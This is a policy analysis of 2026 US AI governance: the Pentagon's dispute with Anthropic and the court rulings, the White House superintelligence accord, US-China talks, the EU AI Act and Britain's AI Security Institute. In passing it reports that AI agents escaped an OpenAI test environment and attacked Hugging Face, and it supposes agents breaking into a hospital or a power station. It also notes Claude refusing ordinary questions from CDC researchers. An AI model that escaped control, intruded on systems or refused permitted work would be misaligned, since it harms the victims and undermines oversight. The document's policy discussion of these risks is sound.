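Even critics of the order can see a need for some compulsory power. CEPA, a think tank, considers the order far too blunt but accepts that voluntary frameworks may need "tools with real coercive weight". Without such a power, officials could not force a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak for models like Fable.

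Export control is a poor way to give the government this power. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran the export-control system at the Commerce Department, writes that controls that are too weak let adversaries obtain the technology, while overly strict ones deprive American companies of revenue and encourage foreign customers to find or build alternatives. He is equally sceptical of technical fixes, because no safeguard is permanent or foolproof, and he admits he has no clearly better policy to offer.

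A statute would not resolve that dilemma, but it could improve how officials decide. Anthropic accepts in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had also asked for protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress must set standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off.

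Such a process could be quick. In an emergency, federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order expires within 14 days unless extended. Congress could let officials suspend a model on similar terms and require them to show their evidence to an independent panel, in secret if necessary, before the suspension expires. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days without any such review.

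A statute could also address dangers that do not involve foreigners. Lutnick's letter neither forbade Anthropic to train a more powerful model nor restricted an American who wanted to use Fable for a crime. It would have been almost useless against a model that escaped human control inside an American data centre. The testing Amodei proposed would cover loss of control and biological weapons as well as hacking, and a law based on it could let officials act against a dangerous model regardless of who is using it.

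## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and its agreements with other developers

Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, had been fighting Anthropic for months by the time he celebrated the export-control order in June 2026. He wanted the American military to be able to do more with Claude, whereas Lutnick thought foreigners could do too much with it.

### The two excluded uses

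American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security work. Claude Gov's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. Officials could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts, most of which neither side disputes.

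The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits. The Pentagon had seemed content with this arrangement. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to surveillance partly because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay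 within the law would not have met that objection. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, has since described the terms more broadly, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic forbade battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have been referring to earlier terms, but by February the two sides were arguing about autonomous weapons and surveillance.

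### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

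Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, in a post on Truth Social, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. As worded, the ban covered even uses unrelated to military work, such as an Army boot supplier using Claude for its payroll.

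Michael wrote a four-page risk memo afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### One company, two statutes

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws that let officials exclude a supplier from sensitive government work. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

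| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

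### The California rulings

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Lin found that officials had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. In his memo, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin saw no evidence of that, since nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

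The timing is less conclusive than she suggests. Hegseth's threat depended on whether Anthropic signed the clause, not on whether it kept quiet, which supports the government's account of his motive. That condition makes sense as a bargaining tactic, but it weakens the government's claim that it feared sabotage, because a saboteur could have signed the contract and carried on.

Lin also ruled that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. She thought a response could have made a difference, because Michael had misunderstood the technology. His memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, but Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The government's lawyers stopped defending the memo's claim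 and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future model.

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read it as covering covert acts, not a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and he had not done so. The government conceded that he had no statutory power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

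Anthropic lost its argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. Lin also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means, but she objected to the punishment of Anthropic that came with that decision.

### The Washington rulings

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. Its order of 8 April, reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), left the § 4713 designation in force while the case went on. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during "an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The United States was at war with Iran, and its forces were using Claude in that war.

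On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, give it unwanted functions or otherwise manipulate it. The majority opinion, written by Judge Gregory Katsas, held that this does not require hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the way Anthropic trains Claude was enough to qualify, because the training could limit what the military can do with the model even if Anthropic makes no further changes to it.

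The judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and they resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence that persuaded them included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential military operation would violate its terms.

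Both look weaker in Lin's order. The researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin also describes a dispute about an operation, which may be the same one. In a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use, but Amodei assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

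The majority accepted that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures but considered the error harmless. It also found that the Pentagon had made the designation because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought § 4713, like § 3252, requires malicious intent.

At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of every frontier model, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. Unpredictability therefore cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded Claude and bought the others; the difference was Anthropic's terms. National Law Review's *D.C.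 Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials may now be able to use a law associated with hostile suppliers against any American company whose restrictions hinder the government.

### The litigation in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law designed for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that relays Reuters. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has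 reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to make that forecast reliable. As of December the court had apparently not ruled on the request.

For now, Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but § 4713 keeps the company out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Mondaq advises contractors that they need not remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

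Anthropic estimates its losses from the exclusion in the billions of dollars, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. Lin had blocked the broadest of the government's original measures within a month, so this fundraising does not prove that those measures were harmless.

### Could the Defense Production Act have forced Anthropic's hand?

Hegseth did not carry out his other threat. Besides the voluntary agreements that might shelter a pause, the Defense Production Act offers three powers that could matter to an AI developer:

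- With a *priority order*, the government can require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before its other orders. The Pentagon does this routinely when it buys weapons.
- With its *allocation* power, the government can direct how materials, services and facilities are distributed. It might reserve part of a data centre for military work.
- With its *information-gathering* power, the government can demand records and testimony from industry. In October 2023 President Biden relied on the Act to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

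Suppose the Pentagon already buys a model from Ash, the imaginary developer, under a contract that bans using the model in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could make three demands of increasing legal difficulty.

It could tell Ash to serve the military before its commercial customers. The Act was written for such orders, and Ash would have few grounds to refuse.

The government could demand the same model without the ban. The Act lets it compel a company to accept and perform a contract, but it is not clear who sets the terms. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". That phrase has two plausible readings. Ash would argue that its ban is one of those terms, while the government would answer that the phrase refers to commercial matters such as price, and that a private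 usage policy cannot override a defence need.

Finally, the Pentagon could order Ash to retrain the model to stop refusing certain instructions. This would be the hardest demand to defend. A supplier may also reject an order for something it does not supply, and a retrained model is arguably a new product. Ash might add that its choices about how a model behaves are a form of speech. The government could point to 2020, when Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators. But General Motors was already preparing to make them, so the order did not test how much the government can force an unwilling company to do.

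The law is unsettled because no court has ruled on a demand like the second or third for an AI model. The government has mostly used the Act for physical goods and with companies that were willing to sell. Hegseth would mainly have needed the second demand, since Anthropic's limits were in its contract. He might also have needed the third if Claude's training made it refuse a task that the new contract allowed.

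Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because the Act is for suppliers essential to national security and the designation is for suppliers that threaten it. The Pentagon could consistently believe both things about Anthropic, since a buyer can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But the remedies are harder to reconcile, because the Act would have forced Anthropic to supply the military and the designation forbade it to do so.

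### Eight other suppliers

In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements to put the technology of eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover "lawful operational use", which is very close to the wording Anthropic had refused. The announcement did not include the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the eight kept its own limits on use. In February Amodei had told his employees that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's reported deal with the Pentagon was "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI was a competitor that was gaining from Anthropic's exclusion.

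The department also said that it wanted to avoid depending on any one vendor. Eight companies are willing to sell to it, so one developer's refusal may change which model the military uses for a task without preventing the task. Hegseth's claim that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations is therefore hard to believe, because a supplier that the military can replace has no veto over what it does.

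The government did not entirely give up Anthropic's technology. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos. News reports cited in Lin's order said that the Pentagon's National Security Agency had begun to use it. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment".

### The memorandum of 5 June

Trump put many of the Pentagon's demands into National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which he signed three days after his order on voluntary testing. Two former officials analyse it for the Council on Foreign Relations: Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. It directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and has four parts that bear on the dispute:

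- Agencies must bring in several competing suppliers quickly, so that none becomes indispensable. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.
- No company may disable, degrade or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies will build their own means of testing AI, including a dedicated test range, and must secure the whole system, from the computing hardware to the model.
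- Commanders and agency heads answer for how their people use AI, within a chain of command that leads up to the president. The Pentagon had 90 days to revise its policy on autonomous weapons.
- Agencies may not use AI for unlawful domestic surveillance.

The surveillance rule does not settle the dispute with Anthropic. Amodei was worried about surveillance that the law permits because lawmakers never imagined what AI could do. Nguyen, who used to lead responsible AI at the National Security Agency, notes that the memorandum does not specify whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress sets the limits. He wants Congress to write them into law.

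The ban on remote shutdown protects the military from having a company switch off a system in the middle of a battle. But it also means that a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model already in use would need official approval before disabling it. The memorandum requires systems that the government itself can control and disconnect, so safety would depend on commanders noticing the problem and being willing to act.

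Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He approves of holding commanders responsible but doubts this will work unless the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

### Who decides?

Hegseth based his case on democratic authority, writing that the commander-in-chief and the American people must determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Michael cited a December 2025 meeting as evidence for this concern. He said Anthropic's leaders expected the military to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If he is right, officers might have had to wait for a private company's permission during an attack, and the Pentagon had good reason to reject that arrangement.

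Anthropic agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and claimed only the right to refuse to sell Claude for uses it considered unsafe. Its supporters in court included 149 former judges, retired senior officers and employees of OpenAI and Google, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its petition for a rehearing, the company argued that American businesses now risk punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

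The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop a boot manufacturer from using Claude. Congress is also an elected authority, and the government conceded that no statute allowed that part of Hegseth's order.

In this dispute, the government used some of its harshest language about an American AI company. Trump accused Anthropic of putting American lives at risk, and Hegseth accused it of betrayal. They complained that Claude might do less than a commander wanted, not that it might cause a catastrophe.

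According to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, a think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon in November by urging the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case. It cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. If Claude is as dangerous as those statements suggest, that is a reason to put more limits on its use, but Hegseth had demanded fewer.

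## The White House accord of September 2026 and what followed

While the Pentagon was in court defending its exclusion of Anthropic, Amodei and several of his rivals were asking the government to help slow AI development. President Trump rejected a slowdown but signed a document in which six technology companies promised to supervise themselves more closely.

### Trump's objections

On 26 September, just after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This concern is a serious objection to a slowdown by American companies alone. But the third step of Amodei's plan was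 cooperation between countries, and Trump had just agreed with Xi to talk about AI risks.

Trump also preferred lawsuits under existing law to new rules. The threat of a lawsuit may make a company more careful about ordinary accidents, but it is much less useful against an extinction-level risk, because no one would survive to sue.

Sacks and Ferguson suspected the companies of wanting to limit competition. If they were right, officials had good reason to write the safety rules and check compliance themselves, but the accord left both jobs to the companies.

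### The text of the accord

Trump and the companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei and Musk. Microsoft and Amazon, which train their own models and also sell their partners' models, are not on the list.

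The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. **Technical controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
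2. **An internal team.** Employees check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside check.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet to set safety standards and best practices. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

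The accord sets no deadlines or penalties. It also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor.

Suppose Ash, the imaginary developer, signs the accord, and one of its agents breaks into a hospital's computers during training. Ash's monitors should notice, its internal team should get the controls repaired, and its auditor should tell the board committee whether the repair worked. Ash could do all of this in private. The four layers don't require it to warn the hospital, inform the government or stop training in the meantime.

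### What the companies already did

The first layer was weaker than the commitments most of the signatories had already made. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The accord contains no such limit. Its promise about unintended hacking is more specific and responds to the summer's break-ins, but developers do not yet know how to guarantee that an agent will never do this.

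The second layer, a required internal team, also resembled existing law. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they ensure their safety plans are carried out inside the company. The accord does not require companies to publish anything about the team's work.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit evaluators, and Amodei wanted evaluators to have continuing access. Under the accord, a company might satisfy the third layer, the outside check, with an annual visit from an auditor who sees only selected records. The check is also voluntary, though Amodei had wanted it to be compulsory. Still, the accord committed Meta and Nvidia, whose heads had not publicly joined the evaluator promise on 12 September.

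OpenAI already had a version of the fourth layer. In 2024 it gave an independent board committee the authority to delay a model's release over safety concerns. The accord does not require that a committee have this authority. A committee's independence would also be fragile at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors.

Amodei had most needed the government's help in coordinating the pace of development, and none of the layers gave the developers that help. The companies promised to meet but received no antitrust protection for what they might agree at those meetings. Trump's signature would probably not protect them either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval did not excuse oil companies that fixed prices.

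### Promises without a regulator

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Binding duties on developers come from state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

The accord might still have some legal force through consumer law. If a company advertised its compliance but had no outside auditor, the FTC could accuse it of deceiving customers. That would be easier to prove than a failure to maintain "robust" controls, because a judge might dismiss "robust" as puffery. But Ferguson's FTC would have to be willing to bring the case, and a company could avoid the charge by admitting it had stopped complying.

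Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to their speed. The companies signed 17 days after Amodei published his essay, much faster than Congress usually passes a law. The companies can also change their methods as models change, while a statute might require outdated tests. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" and said it should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended.

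The flexibility also lets a company weaken its controls when they become burdensome. This is most likely when a competitor is about to overtake it, which is also when the controls matter most.

Another defence is that voluntary promises do not give foreign rivals an advantage. This is true of the accord mainly because it doesn't make anyone slow down, so the defence is weak against critics who think the speed of development is itself dangerous.

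The accord could also favour the largest companies if Congress turned standards written by these six into law. Congress could reduce that danger by exempting small developers from the heavier duties and by having officials write the standards.

The accord was public, but the government had not published the voluntary framework for testing models before release that Trump ordered in June. On 9 September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, urged him to release it. Secrecy makes sense for tests that could teach hackers what to try, but it is harder to justify for the rules about who gets early access to a model and what happens if the model fails.

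### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allowed. Under Marine Corps guidance, the two terms cover the same technologies, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), and the rules for using them have not changed. The new usage could confuse the debate over the Sanders and Casar bill, because a ban on superintelligence now sounds like a ban on software the government already uses.

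On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term and took charge of the intelligence community in August 2026. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

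Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three other members: Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the group will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

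The Force appears to have no power to license, test or stop a model. Its job is to coordinate the federal government, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator. But its members have considerable power in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency is investigating the developers, and Michael wrote the memo that supported Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. A company that the Force consults may therefore not feel free to refuse a member's request.

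Trump told the group to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". The group could still recommend limits on developers in its report, but the people he asked to judge the dangers of the AI race are already committed to winning it.

### The Pentagon's renamed office

On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its programmes, open contract competitions and partnerships will continue. The office's stated mission is to use AI, not to regulate the companies that develop it. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said the mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain".

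The office now tells the public less about itself. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its new website names only Stanley and his deputy, although earlier versions listed other officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not say who runs the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that helps commanders follow a battle and analyse intelligence.

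Secrecy about who heads a major programme is harder to justify than the usual secrecy about military staff. Trump's June memorandum relies on officials to answer for how their people use AI. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail".

### Talks with China

China's commerce ministry said American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Trump and Xi then agreed at the White House to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

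Such a channel could be useful even if neither country limits its developers. If an escaped American AI agent shut down a Chinese power station, Beijing might suspect a military attack, and a prompt explanation could prevent retaliation. But American officials could explain the incident only if they knew about it, and the accord does not require developers to tell them.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants the talks to also address what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the dialogue closer to the international cooperation Amodei proposed.

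Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

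The missing text matters because Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Under the second version, a general could approve an attack and let drones choose every target. In 2024 Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer commitment that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

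The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. In Shenzhen, Trump said AI had "some bad elements" that required care but opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

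UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* said the next session of the AI dialogue would be on 27 November. It is unclear whether that session took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could give the accord's promises legal force, and some members had proposed stronger measures before the companies signed it. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Unlike the accord, the bill would put the government in charge of testing. Developers would have to submit their most advanced systems to an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

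Another Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, dates from February. A 2024 bill with almost the same name would have written CAISI's predecessor into law. That would have made the centre harder for a president to abolish, but it would not have made it a regulator.

Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, adding that "it can't wait until 2027". Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

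## Responses in the European Union, Britain, Australia and China

Congress could regulate OpenAI and Anthropic directly because both are American companies. Governments elsewhere have less power over them, and their leverage comes mostly from things a foreign developer wants, such as customers or sites for data centres. European and British merger reviews had not covered the danger of AI models, so any power to deal with it had to come from other laws.

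### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The basic duties are paperwork, such as technical documentation and a summary of the training data.

The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. Because this definition would be hard to apply to a particular model, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European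 Commission can add smaller models to the class.

Article 55 of the Act then requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

Releasing the model under an open licence does not remove these duties, as the news site Arab48 points out.

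In 2025, independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed it. Signatories write their own safety frameworks and decide how much risk to accept, much as developers do in California. But unlike California, the Commission can reject a developer's judgment.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

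The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents and conduct its own evaluation of a model. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far above California's maximum for a single violation.

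The recall power resembles the one Amodei asked Congress to create, but it applies only in the EU. European customers would lose access to a recalled model, though the developer could still run it in California or train a stronger one.

The Commission used its new powers within weeks, as technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It sent two sets of information requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some press reports merge the two, giving the impression that all 30 had to explain their safety practices. The Commission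 has not named the recipients, though Arab48 reports that they included Chinese companies.

Mätzler, who represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That is more plausible than Mondaq's date of 29 August, which was a Saturday. He adds that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

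On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was also building secure test environments so that it would not depend on the developers' own accounts. As of early December, it had apparently taken no formal decision against any developer, and an information request does not imply a violation.

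The summer's incidents point to a weakness in the Act. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from one of OpenAI's own test environments. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, which is a reasonable reading for a model that will later go on sale in Europe. But a developer that kept its best model for its own research in America could argue that it had no obligations to the Commission. OpenAI did not make that argument about the Hugging Face attack, since Euractiv reports that it notified the EU under the Act.

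### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has no statute on frontier AI, but it has a respected testing body, which it founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the Trump administration similarly turned the American AI Safety Institute into CAISI.

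The institute's new name came with closer ties to the security state. Kyle announced a team that would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, and said the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the wider national-security community. That community includes the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. In October 2026 the government said the centre and the institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies officials usually plan for (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)).

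Developers often let the institute test models before release. In April 2026 it published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing. The model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, and got through 22 steps on average. No earlier model had completed the attack. But the simulated network had no defenders watching it, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

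The institute needed Anthropic's agreement to do this work, and it could not have delayed a release if the results had been worse. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers assured MPs they would not release unsafe models, yet each company applies its own threshold and judges its own compliance. The committee wants ministers to decide how much risk society should accept, and a separate regulator to enforce those limits, with power to pause dangerous training or prohibit a release.

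The government gave the institute another £120 million in its October budget package, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for better tests, but it does not give the institute a right to carry them out.

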